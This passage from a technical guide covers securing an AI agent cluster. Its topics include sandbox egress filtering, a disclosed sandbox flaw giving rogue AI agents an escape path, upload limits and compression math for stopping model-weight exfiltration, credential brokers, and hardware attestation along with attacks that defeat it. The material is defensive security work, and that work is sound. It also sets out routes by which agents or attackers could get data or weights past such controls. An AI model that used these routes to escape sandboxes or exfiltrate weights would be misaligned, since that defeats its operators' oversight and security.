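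If the proxy checks only site names and the list includes a public code-hosting site, a worker can upload data to any account there, including an attacker's. To prevent this, the proxy has to read the request. For each sandbox, Cloudflare's proxy creates a separate *certificate authority*, a key used to certify websites' identities, and makes the sandbox trust it. The proxy can then impersonate the site, decrypt the request, check it and encrypt it again. The private key stays outside the sandbox. If sandboxes shared one key and a worker obtained it, that worker could impersonate websites to the other sandboxes.

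Decryption makes the proxy a more attractive target, since the proxy can then read everything the worker sends, including any passwords. Decryption also breaks programs that accept only a particular site's certificate. Vercel decrypts traffic only when a rule requires it, which seems a sensible compromise.

### An approved server that passes data on

A firewall that correctly checks which servers a sandbox contacts can still miss data that an approved server passes on. In October 2026, the security company AIR disclosed a flaw of this kind in the network filtering of Vercel Sandbox. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that code in the sandbox could exploit the way servers check digital certificates to make an approved server contact an unapproved one and pass data to it. The sandbox itself contacted only approved servers, so its firewall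 did not detect the problem.

The allowlist was meant to control where data ended up, but it only controlled where the first connection went. In the graph, the firewall had removed the arrow from the worker to the attacker's server, but data could still get there through the approved server. Two months earlier, Tuttle had written that the security boundary includes every destination the operator permits. AIR's co-founder said Vercel needed more time because it was unclear how to fix the flaw. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited it but couldn't rule that out.

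A sandbox provider can't control what other companies' servers do after they receive a request. A private cluster has an advantage because its code workers need to reach only internal destinations, and the operator can block outgoing connections from those destinations. The operator can't do this for the outside services that the controller is allowed to use, so the operator should approve few of them and choose ones that don't fetch addresses supplied by their clients.

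### Filling a package mirror in advance

A mirror that fetches packages on demand sends text chosen by a worker, the package's name, to the outside world. A prefilled mirror needs a separate machine that no worker can contact. This machine downloads approved versions from public collections, checks each file's fingerprint, and copies the files to the mirror. Workers can read from the mirror but can't write to it.

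Automating the approvals can restore the path. If the downloading machine reads the mirror's log and fetches every package that a worker asked for and didn't find, the workers control its requests again, with a delay. They also control its requests if it follows a project's dependency list, because code workers can edit that file. A person, or a rule based on information the workers can't change, has to approve each new package.

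The mirror may delay a developer who wants to try an unfamiliar library by an hour or a day, and a team that does this often will look for ways around it. Tuttle suggests installing packages during a trusted setup stage and removing access to the package collection before any generated code runs. This is more convenient, but many packages run their own scripts during installation, so the setup stage is only as trustworthy as the packages. It should take place before the worker receives any private data or credentials. The operator should also check that removing access closes connections that are already open.

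For organisations that keep on-demand fetching, GitLab recommends blocking package service functions that downloading clients never need, such as administration and access token renewal. The service should be able to reach only the package collections it serves. Normal traffic consists of short connections and small downloads that mostly succeed, so unusual activity stands out. GitLab suggests alerts for long connections, large outgoing transfers, and runs of requests for packages that don't exist. These measures make an attack harder to carry out and easier to notice, but some data can still leave in the requests.

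### Enforcing the rules in two places

The host's firewall and a separate network firewall should both enforce the connection table. Traffic between two of the 20 workers on one host never reaches the network firewall, so the host's firewall has to block it. But an attacker who escapes from a microVM and takes over the host can switch off the host's firewall. The network firewall runs on other hardware, so it still limits that host to the connections the table allows.

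The second layer also helps when the first one fails by accident. A network firewall that allowed only the connections in the table would have stopped both the DNS lookups and the ICMP traffic in the Docker cases. The second layer helps less if one program generates both sets of rules from the same file, since an error in the file then appears in both. Someone should write the short network list separately and compare it with the first layer's rules.

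Workers must not be able to change either set of rules. Vercel's firewall runs outside the microVM, so even an administrator inside the microVM can't turn it off. But Vercel and Cloudflare both let customers change a sandbox's network policy while it runs, and anyone with the credential for this can open the sandbox to the network. In the example cluster, only the controller has that credential, and the controller can choose only from a few fixed policies. The network firewall is configured through a management network that neither the workers nor their hosts can reach. The rules must also not come from a file in the user's project, because a worker could rewrite the file before the next session.

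### Limiting how fast weights can leave

A model server has to send answers, so the operator can't block all its outgoing traffic, but can limit how fast it sends data. If a file contains *S* bytes and the connection carries *r* bytes a second, copying the file takes at least *S*/*r* seconds. The full-precision weights in the example cluster take up 600 GB. At 1 Gbit/s, or 125 MB a second, copying them would take at least 4,800 seconds, or 80 minutes. At 10 kB a second, it would take at least 60 million seconds, or about 694 days.

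This limit is low but realistic. If a model server returns 4-byte token IDs, 50 sessions that each generate 50 tokens a second need 10 kB a second. A team with 60 sessions would need 12 kB a second if they all generated text at once, which is unlikely because sessions spend much of their time running commands. Returning token scores instead would require a connection of 1.5 GB a second, which could carry all the weights out in less than seven minutes.

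Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) argues in detail for this defence. It offers a guess of 25% that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to break into the building, and 60% that they would be at least a useful line of defence. In May 2025, Anthropic announced preliminary bandwidth controls for the systems that hold its weights. The controls are also meant to reveal theft, since an attacker who tries to send data out faster produces unusual traffic that security systems can detect and block.

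An attacker can steal the weights faster by compressing them first. An operator who compresses a model needs it to run well immediately, but a thief can compress it much further and retrain it later. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) used this approach to compress a model with 1.5 billion parameters by a factor of about 16. After retraining, it lost only 1.6% on a standard knowledge test. The retraining used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. They also found signs that larger models compress better, and estimated that attackers could compress models by a factor of 16 to 100.

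| What leaves the server | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 kB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 600 GB | 80 minutes | 694 days |
| Weights compressed 16 times | 5 minutes | 43 days |
| Weights compressed 100 times | 48 seconds | 7 days |
| A project of 1 MB | 8 milliseconds | 100 seconds |
| A password of 20 characters | Less than a microsecond | 2 milliseconds |

The upper ratio is uncertain because the performance tests covered only small models. Both ratios also assume that weights are stored at 16 bits each. If the operator already stores them at 8 bits, the 300 GB file still takes 347 days to leave uncompressed, but a thief can compress it by only about half the stated ratios.

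Brown and colleagues also model the chance that a theft succeeds before anyone notices. If a theft takes *T* days and the defender has probability *p* of detecting it each day, it succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a 694-day theft succeeds about 0.1% of the time, a 43-day theft 65%, and a seven-day theft 93%. A rate limit therefore needs good monitoring alongside it, especially if the attacker can compress the model well.

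*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) relates these times to what the defender can do. A very fast leak is over before anyone can respond. One that takes days or weeks gives an incident team a chance to stop it, while one that takes years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. The paper also notes that attackers can leak the weights faster by splitting them among many servers. With four servers each leaking 10 kB a second, the leak takes 174 days instead of 694. The operator should therefore also limit the combined outbound traffic from all the servers.

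The limit has to cover every outgoing connection, including those for logs and crash reports, and run outside the server. It can't apply to the file store's connection to the GPU servers, which must be fast enough to load a model in a minute or so, so the firewall has to ensure that the weights can go only to those servers.

Rate limits barely protect small secrets, as the last row of the table shows. A random 32-byte key contains 256 bits. To make stealing it take 694 days, the operator would have to limit the worker to one bit every 2.7 days, which is too slow for any useful work. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) likewise concludes that low rates can slow the theft of weights but can't prevent the theft of small secrets. Operators can instead protect a password by keeping it out of the worker or by making a stolen copy nearly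 useless.

### Short-lived credentials for one session

The usefulness of a stolen credential depends on what it permits and how long it works. In April, Daytona (2026) published an advisory about a credential that could end up inside its sandboxes. The credential carried all the permissions of the account that had started the sandbox, including access to the organisation's other sandboxes. Because it was genuine, any misuse would have looked like ordinary activity in the logs. Daytona fixed the flaw in under five hours by making its proxy remove the credential before forwarding requests to the sandbox.

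Giving each session its own identity limits what an attacker can do with a stolen credential and makes the logs more useful, because operators can trace each request to its session. Issuing these identities by hand would be impractical for 1,200 sessions a day. A *workload identity* system automatically gives each running program a short-lived credential that proves its identity.

The best-known standard for this is SPIFFE. According to the glossary entry *SPIFFE*, an agent program on each machine uses evidence from the platform to establish what a workload is, and the workload then receives a signed document containing its name. The workload doesn't need a password to obtain the document, so it doesn't have to hold one that could be stolen. SecureW2's *Workload Identity* gives default lifetimes of one hour for certificates, which identify the two ends of a connection, and five minutes for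 tokens, which a program attaches to individual requests.

Short certificate lifetimes help mainly after the attacker has lost access to the worker. Hostile code that is still running can request a new certificate whenever the old one expires. In the example cluster, the controller therefore also rejects a credential as soon as its session ends, even if the certificate has 50 minutes left. The host supplies much of the evidence about what is running, so an attacker who controls it can probably obtain the identities of all 20 workers on it. Releasing keys only after hardware attestation addresses part of that problem.

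The receiving service also needs to know which user the worker is acting for. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* uses a certificate to identify the calling service and a token to identify the user and agent it is calling for. If the file store checked only that a request came from a genuine code worker, any worker could fetch any developer's project.

### Anthropic's environment key and per-session secret

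In Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes, an *environment key* lets a customer's machine fetch jobs from a queue and send results to any session in that environment. Each job can also carry a narrower *per-session secret*, which the worker uses instead of the environment key while it handles that job.

| | Environment key | Per-session secret |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fetching jobs and submitting results | Serving one session |
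| Scope | Every session in the environment | One session |
| Access to memory stores | Refused | Allowed for stores attached to the session |
| Where it belongs | A secrets manager, and the trusted machine that fetches jobs | The sandbox that serves the session |

Anthropic tells customers to keep the per-session secret out of sandbox images, shared storage and logs. Someone who steals an environment key can submit false results to other people's sessions, but can't use the key to access memory stores. Customers who run untrusted code can limit this risk by creating a separate environment, with its own key, for each group of users.

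The environment key may still end up inside the sandbox, as in the Kubernetes Agent Sandbox guide, perhaps because an older version of the program there expects it. The per-session secret then doesn't protect other sessions. An operator can check for this by searching the environment variables and files in a running sandbox for the key.

### Brokers that add the secret outside the worker

Some jobs need a credential for another service. For example, if the developer whose test failed asks the system to upload the repair to the company's code server, the system needs a token. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that in most production systems the agent itself held such tokens, so anyone who compromised the agent also got the tokens.

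A *credential broker* holds the token and adds it to requests after they leave the worker. The code worker prepares the upload without a token. The host's firewall redirects the request to the broker, which decrypts it, identifies the session, and checks that the session may make the request. The broker then adds the token and sends the request to the code server over a new encrypted connection. Before passing the reply to the worker, the broker should search it for the token, because some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages.

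Vercel builds this into its firewall and lets customers restrict a credential to particular sites, addresses within a site, and types of request. Anthropic's hosted service has a similar feature. Kernel provides a service that agents can call. In its setup guide, the customer stores the key in a vault with a list of approved hosts, and the real key goes only into requests to those hosts.

A broker prevents hostile code from copying a credential and using it later from another machine. This is a substantial gain, but the code can still use the credential through the broker. Each broker also adds an arrow to the graph, from the worker through the broker to the service.

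### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates the underlying problem with an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given its compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the billing records.

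The user had no permission to change the billing file, and the compiler broke none of its instructions. The compiler had authority from both the user and the operators, but it could not specify which authority it was using for a given action. Hardy called such a program a *confused deputy*. He rejected the idea of making the compiler recognise the billing file's name, because the directory held other sensitive files and would gain more. The company tried letting programs choose between their two authorities before each action, but some programs needed more than two. The rules kept growing, and Hardy once counted fourteen "ands" and "ors" in the conditions for opening a file.

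His solution was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies an object and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler, and the compiler would never need to interpret a file name.

A credential broker can easily become a confused deputy. Suppose its token allows writes to all four teams' projects on the code server, and one team's code worker sends a request to upload a change to another team's project. The worker never receives the token, the destination is on the approved list, and uploading is an approved type of request. If the broker checks only the destination and the request type, it adds the token and the code server accepts the change.

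A capability would prevent this. When the session starts, the controller registers with the broker a reference to one branch, or working copy, of one project. The worker sends that reference with the content to upload, and the broker fills in the project's name. If the code server can issue a token that covers only that project, the broker should use it, so that a mistake in the broker can't affect the other teams. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents generally, because agents constantly act on behalf of one party while reading text from another.

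Attackers can also cause a broker to send a secret to the wrong destination. Docker Sandboxes keeps developers' keys outside the sandbox, but Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, published in November 2026, describes a way around that protection. A developer could approve a harmless agent kit (a packaged configuration for an agent), and a later update to the kit could then have the real key sent to an attacker. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0. The developer's approval should have covered only one version of the kit and one list of destinations, with any change requiring a new approval. It is safer still for the operator to set each secret's destinations and prevent kits and projects from adding to them.

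A capability limits which objects a worker can affect but not what the worker does to them. The code worker in the example can still upload a harmful change to the developer's own branch, and the broker can't tell from the address that the change is harmful. The organisation can reduce this risk by limiting the capability to uploads to a new branch, with no right to delete anything or merge into the main version. A person then has to review the change before anyone else runs it.

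## Using attestation before releasing work and secrets

In the example cluster, anyone who controls a GPU host can read the weights and prompts on it. Encrypting the weights in the file store doesn't prevent this, because the model server needs the key to load them. Attestation lets the organisation verify that a machine has started approved software in a protected mode before sending it the key and the prompts.

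### One exchange from start to finish

The IETF's *RFC 9334*, the attestation architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, defines three central roles. The *attester* produces evidence about itself, the *verifier* appraises that evidence, and the *relying party* uses the result to decide whether to deal with the attester. In the cluster, the attester is a model server's virtual machine. The relying party is a *key service*, a small trusted program that runs on its own machine and holds the key to the encrypted weights. The verifier can run beside the key service or belong to an outside company.

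A model server obtains the key as follows:

1. As the virtual machine starts, each piece of software measures the next one before running it. This is *measured boot*.
2. The server creates a temporary pair of keys. The private key stays in protected memory, and anyone may see the public key.
3. The key service sends a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurements, the nonce and a hash of the server's public key.
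5. The verifier checks that the signature comes from a genuine processor and that the nonce is the right one. It then compares the measurements with its reference values.
6. The verifier applies a policy. It might reject a machine in debugging mode, for example, even if every measurement matches.
7. The key service encrypts the weights' key with the public key from the report and sends it to the server, which alone can decrypt it.

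The nonce prevents an attacker from replaying a report that the machine signed before it was compromised. If the report did not include the public key, an attacker on the network could forward a genuine report from an uncompromised server with their own key attached, and the key service would encrypt the secret for the attacker.

The verifier also needs information from other parties. A draft in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists endorsements, such as a manufacturer's certificate for its chips, and reference values. In a private cluster, the operator has to supply the reference values for any software it builds itself.

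### Building a measurement as a chain of hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The hardware keeps a register that starts at zero when the machine starts. To record a component, it joins the register's current value to the component's fingerprint and hashes the result:

new value = H(old value, fingerprint)

Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value or remove an earlier entry without a restart.

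A toy version of H shows the effect. It multiplies the old value by 31, adds the fingerprint, and keeps the remainder after division by 997. In the last two columns, someone has changed the boot loader, the program that loads the kernel.

| Component | Original fingerprint | Register | Fingerprint after the change | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Boot loader | 85 | 893 | 86 | 894 |
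| Kernel | 630 | 397 | 630 | 428 |
| Model server's image | 274 | 617 | 274 | 581 |

A verifier checking for 617 rejects the machine, even though three of its four components are unchanged. The toy function is easy to cheat. An attacker could also replace the kernel with one whose fingerprint is 599, which would return the register to 397 and the final value to 617. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a file that cancels out another change.

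The final value doesn't show which component changed, so machines usually also keep a log of the individual fingerprints. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log and checks that the result matches the signed value. Legitimate updates also change the signed value, so the operator has to add a new reference value before each update, or the key service won't serve the updated machines.

### Measured boot with a TPM

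A *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM) is a security chip, found in most servers, that holds these registers and signs their values. In *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a reference design by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, the TPM's measurements cover the boot process, the operating system and the workload's program files.

Measured boot only records what starts, whereas *secure boot* refuses to start software without an approved signature. The two complement each other because old software with a known flaw can still have a valid signature, in which case secure boot would let it start but measured boot would record it.

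A TPM protects the organisation from someone who altered a machine's software before it started. It suits the ten CPU hosts because the operator rebuilds them every day from a known image. The controller can require a TPM report before it gives a host any sessions or credentials. If an intruder has changed the host's boot software to survive the rebuild, the measurement will differ and the host will get no work. A TPM doesn't encrypt memory, so an administrator or intruder who takes over the running host can still read everything in it.

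### Confidential virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP are trusted execution environments that protect a whole virtual machine, which is then called a *confidential virtual machine*. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that each one has its own temporary encryption key. The processor encrypts the machine's data when writing it to main memory and decrypts it when reading it back, so the hypervisor has access only to encrypted data.

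These features treat the host's firmware, operating system, hypervisor and administrators as possible attackers. They protect the virtual machine's confidentiality and integrity, but not its availability.

They also don't protect users from a compromised program inside the virtual machine, so the separation of teams and the network rules remain necessary.

### Bringing NVIDIA GPUs inside the protection

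A model server's data spends most of its time on the GPU, a separate device that can't read a confidential virtual machine's private memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how these GPUs receive the data securely. During start-up, the driver in the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on encryption keys. The driver then encrypts data and places it in a *bounce buffer*, an area of memory that the host can also read. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. Blackwell GPUs paired with newer processors can instead use TDISP, a standard that lets the GPU access the virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted connection.

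GPU memory itself isn't encrypted. According to Gu and colleagues, a hardware barrier keeps the host out of the protected region, which can cover about 90% of the memory. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package and probe the connections inside.

The GPU also has to pass attestation before it runs any computation. Gu and colleagues describe the process for the H100, a Hopper GPU:

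- The verifier collects a chain of five certificates that links the GPU's own key to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of the last certificate, so a compromised driver can't substitute a false one.
- It asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
- It obtains a signed report with 64 measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings.
- It downloads the reference values for that firmware and driver version from another NVIDIA service and compares them.

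If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

In the example cluster, model servers can't contact outside services, so the operator could run the verifier on a separate machine and allow only that machine to reach NVIDIA's services. This adds an arrow to the internet in the network graph, but from a machine that runs no model or user code.

Hopper's protected mode works with either one GPU or all eight in a server, and it leaves traffic between the eight unencrypted. The example cluster's 141 GB GPUs match NVIDIA's H200, a Hopper model. On that hardware, the cluster's two virtual machines with four GPUs each could not use protected mode. Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs and allows groups of one, two, four or eight.

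Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, started two confidential virtual machines side by side on a Blackwell B300 server, each with four GPUs. Both passed GPU attestation, but software problems kept Yin and Wang from running computations on four-GPU groups. They also note that the program configuring the connections between GPUs runs on the host, outside the attested environment. A tenant can check that its connections are healthy but not which program configured them.

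| Protection | Whom it protects | Against whom | What they must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured boot with a TPM | The controller | Someone who altered the host's software before it started | The TPM, and everyone who can administer the running host |
| Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP | The owner of the data and software in the virtual machine | The host's software and administrators | The processor and all software in the virtual machine |
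| NVIDIA's protected mode | The same owner, for data on the GPU | The same attackers, and anyone reading the link between processor and GPU | Both of the above, and NVIDIA's hardware, firmware and driver |

With the last two protections on, the builder can reduce the GPU host's row in the permission table to a single permission, stopping the server. This does not hold if an attacker finds a flaw in the hardware or can physically attack it.

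### The Anthropic and Pattern Labs design

The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic involves three parties. The model's owner wants to hide the weights, the user wants to hide the prompts, and the company that runs the machines wants to assure them that it can't see the weights or the prompts. Each party treats the others as possible attackers. Protecting weights and protecting prompts are separate goals, and a system can implement one without the other.

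The protected program is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, so anyone can inspect it. It fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key much as in the exchange above, and runs the model. Often the loader sends the weights' key in encrypted form along with its report, and the key service holds only a second key that decrypts it. The key service therefore never handles the 300 GB weights file.

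The key service can be in one of three places:

| Location | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider that runs the model | It often has built-in support for checking attestation | The provider, or anyone who takes over the owner's account, could change the policy and decrypt the weights |
| A machine that the model's owner controls | Nobody at the provider can change the policy | The owner has to build the checks correctly and secure the connection |
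| Inside the protected environment | The key never leaves it | Current products make it hard to store the key across restarts |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require the third option. In the example cluster, one organisation owns the weights and the machines, and it mainly wants to protect the weights from an intruder on a GPU host. A key service on a separate machine does this with less work, provided GPU host administrators can't change its policy.

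Old reference values are a danger in every version. Suppose the operator replaces a flawed loader, but the key service still accepts the old loader's measurement. An attacker can then start the old loader, pass attestation, and exploit the flaw to steal the weights. The operator has to remove the old value as soon as they have updated the last machine. Under the design, the operator should also log every use of the key and, for particularly risky models, keep the key service offline except when a server needs to start.

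A measurement is useful only if someone knows what the measured program does, so the design requires that every party can read the loader's source code and confirm that the compiled program matches it. The best method is a *reproducible build*, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Without one, whoever compiles the loader could add a function that leaks data, and attestation would correctly report the altered program's measurement.

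### OpenPcc

*OpenPcc* (2026) focuses on prompts. Its prototype runs a small model, Llama 3 8B, in vLLM on one H100 inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. The user's program is the relying party and sends nothing until the server passes attestation.

The server creates a key pair when it starts. It sends Intel's verification service its public key, along with evidence from both the processor and the GPU. The service hashes the public key together with its own nonce and puts the hash in a signed *token* that covers both devices. (This token is a short signed statement, not the kind of token a model reads.) A gateway stores the token, passes it to users, and forwards their encrypted requests.

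The user's program then confirms Intel's signature, compares the token's contents with its own policy, and recalculates the hash to confirm that the public key belongs to the attested server. If all three checks succeed, it uses the public key to set up encryption that only the server can undo. The user doesn't have to trust the gateway with the content, because the gateway can't read it. The server is supposed to erase each prompt and its cached data before sending the answer.

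The design is sound, but the prototype is weaker than the paper's comparison table suggests. The table gives *OpenPcc* full marks for hiding users' identities and for reproducible builds, but the prototype has neither the relay that would hide a user's network address nor a reproducible image. The paper lists both as future work. The user's policy also accepts a processor whose security updates are out of date. The implementation section mentions checking the virtual machine's firmware measurement, but not the measurements of the kernel or vLLM. A builder who copies the design should add the missing checks and reject processors with out-of-date security updates unless there is a specific reason to accept them.

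The server also keeps the same private key until it restarts, so someone who extracted the key could decrypt any recorded traffic from that period. In the example cluster, the nightly restart would limit the exposure to one day of traffic.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs the larger models behind Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones and computers. It is the only one of these three designs that serves consumers on a large scale. The user's device encrypts each request so that only an attested server can read it, and another company's relay hides the user's network address. To connect a request to a person, an attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the server that handled the request.

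Apple also publishes its server software in a *transparency log*, a public record that outsiders can check for changes. Devices send data only to servers running software from that log. A malicious version would therefore have to be published where researchers could find it, which is a strong deterrent even if nobody inspects it in time. Outsiders can examine the software but can't rebuild all of it, because Apple has released only part of the source code and build process.

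*OpenPcc* criticises Apple for both running the service and making the hardware that attests to it. Apple could in principle forge an attestation report alone, whereas a dishonest operator using Intel and NVIDIA hardware would need a hardware flaw or a manufacturer's help. However, users of *OpenPcc* still have to trust both manufacturers and Intel's verification service, so the separation between operator and manufacturer is less complete than it sounds.

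| | Anthropic and Pattern Labs | *OpenPcc* | Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Reference design | Research prototype | In commercial use |
| Mainly protects | Weights, prompts or both | Prompts | Prompts |
| Relying party | Key service for weights, user for prompts | User's program | User's device |
| Who vouches for the hardware | The chosen manufacturer or cloud provider | Intel and NVIDIA | Apple |
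| How outsiders check the software | Source code and reproducible builds | Open source, but no reproducible image yet | Public log and part of the source code |
| Can another organisation run it | Yes, after building it | Yes | No |

A private cluster can combine parts of all three. The key service releases the key for the weights as Anthropic and Pattern Labs propose. The controller checks each model server before sending it prompts, as the user's program does in *OpenPcc*. An internal version of Apple's log, on a machine that the build team can't alter, would record every reference value the organisation approves. This would help investigators find out whether someone had briefly approved a malicious image.

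In the configuration from earlier, the parser converts prompts to token numbers on a CPU machine, so it handles them unencrypted. Protecting only the GPU server would leave the prompts exposed on the CPU machine. The parser should run in its own confidential virtual machine and pass the same checks.

### How much speed the protection costs

Published performance losses vary widely, and software settings and the type of request explain much of the difference. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Khan, Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used a server with eight B200 GPUs. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives NVIDIA's own B300 results. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used one H100 rented from Google's cloud. All the tests in this table used Intel TDX.

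| Source | GPUs | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Busy servers running several models | 13–27% |
| Khan and colleagues | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, with 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| Khan and colleagues | Eight B200s | The same model, with 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | 14.4% |
| Khan and colleagues | One B200 | Qwen3-8B on unmodified serving software | 34–39% |
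| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| *OpenPcc* | One H100 | Llama 3 8B | 3.8% (median) |

Wang and colleagues report 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models because they divide the difference between the unprotected and protected speeds by the protected speed. Operators can use these figures to plan how much extra capacity they need to serve the same load. NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of normal performance comes from the better end of its results.

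The GPU's arithmetic is hardly affected. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's work, at 99.8% of normal speed. The slowdown comes from communication between the virtual machine and the GPU. Every transfer through the bounce buffer has a fixed set-up time, and transfers that would normally overlap have to run one at a time.

In one test, Yin and Wang found that a common type of small copy took 1,389 microseconds in protected mode, compared with 32 without protection. The 1,138 copies of this type accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. vLLM added to the delay by preparing the next step while the previous result was still being copied. This normally saves time, but in protected mode the copies queued behind each other. Turning the feature off raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, compared with 4,522 without protection. Most of the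 B300 results come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

Khan and colleagues found a related delay when the processor gives work to the GPU. Protected mode adds about 12 microseconds each time, and vLLM did this about 185 times per step in their test, adding 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. The remedy is to record a whole sequence of GPU work once, as a *CUDA graph*, and start it with a single instruction. With software patches and graphs that covered more of the work, the performance loss on one GPU fell below 1% in most tests.

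Encrypting the links between GPUs reduces their bandwidth by 10 to 18%, and no software patch removes that loss. The effect is greatest when a model reads a long prompt and writes a short answer, as coding agents often do. Khan and colleagues measured a 14.5% loss in one such test, with about 32,000 tokens in and 256 out on four B200s. Some of the usual speed features were turned off in that test, and an agent whose earlier prompt is still in the KV cache has less to read. Even so, the builder of the example cluster should plan for a loss nearer 15% than 1.5% until tests with real sessions show otherwise. A server that could just supply 60 sessions with 50 tokens a second each would then supply each with about 43.

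Loading a model can slow down much more. In Yin and Wang's tests, vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model onto a protected B300. At that rate, the 75 GB for one GPU in the example cluster would take nearly six minutes, instead of the minute assumed earlier for a whole server. Their improved loader, which sends data through several channels at once, loaded the same model in 8.4 seconds, so how long a team waits after its model server crashes depends on the loader.

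### Reusing an attestation result

None of the Blackwell studies measured attestation itself. In *OpenPcc*, a full check took 3.3 seconds the first time and 2.03 seconds once the system was warm. Most of that time was spent in the software that collects the evidence and contacts the vendors' services. The user's own three checks took 1.5 milliseconds. Adding two seconds to every request would be unacceptable, so the controller has to reuse attestation results.

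If a check takes *c* seconds, the controller reuses the result for *T* seconds, and the server receives *r* requests a second, the average checking time per request is *c*/(*rT*) seconds. For example, if a check takes two seconds, the controller reuses its result for ten minutes, and one team's server receives five requests a second, the check covers 3,000 requests, at about 0.7 milliseconds each.

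| Reuse period | Requests per check | Average cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2,000 ms |
| 1 minute | 300 | 6.7 ms |
| 5 minutes | 1,500 | 1.3 ms |
| 10 minutes | 3,000 | 0.7 ms |
| 1 hour | 18,000 | 0.1 ms |

The extra time saved by a longer period soon becomes negligible. Extending it from ten minutes to an hour saves about half a millisecond per request, but the controller may then rely on evidence up to six times as old. The first request after a result expires also waits two seconds, which the averages don't show. The controller can avoid that wait by starting the next check in the background shortly before the old result expires.

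With ten minutes between checks, the evidence can be up to ten minutes old. If the operator learns of a serious flaw and withdraws a reference value just after a check, the controller could send another 3,000 prompts to the affected server before the next one. The controller should discard stored results whenever the reference values or the policy change. A restart with different software is less of a problem, because the new virtual machine doesn't have the old private key and can't decrypt requests meant for the old machine. More frequent checks wouldn't reveal a break-in that happened after start-up.

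Intel's tokens expire after five minutes, so *OpenPcc* couldn't use a ten-minute period without changing its verification service. Having the verifier set the expiry time is a useful safeguard because a careless relying party can't extend it.

The key service should require a new nonce and a full check for each release, rather than reuse earlier attestation results. Someone who obtains the weights' key can keep it and decrypt any copy of the file they steal later, whereas a controller that sends a prompt to the wrong server can stop sending more. The four model servers restart once a night, so the checks take about eight seconds a day in total.

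## Where attestation fails as evidence

A valid report sent by a model server to the key service is evidence of the server's safety only if the signing key has never left the hardware, the measured software has no exploitable flaw, and nothing important has changed since the measurement. The report must also come from the machine at the other end of the connection, and nobody else can have a way into that machine. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found practical cases in which these assumptions were false.

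### Reading encrypted memory with a cheap device

A processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory, but the encrypted data travels along wires to the memory modules. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. All three worked against SGX, an older Intel feature that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

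| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer type |
| Processors | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under $50 | Under $1,000 |
| What the device does | Records encrypted data | Redirects memory accesses | Records encrypted data |
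| What the researchers gained | An SGX attestation key | Access to SGX-protected memory, and false attestation for AMD SEV-SNP | The Intel key behind SGX and TDX attestation, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

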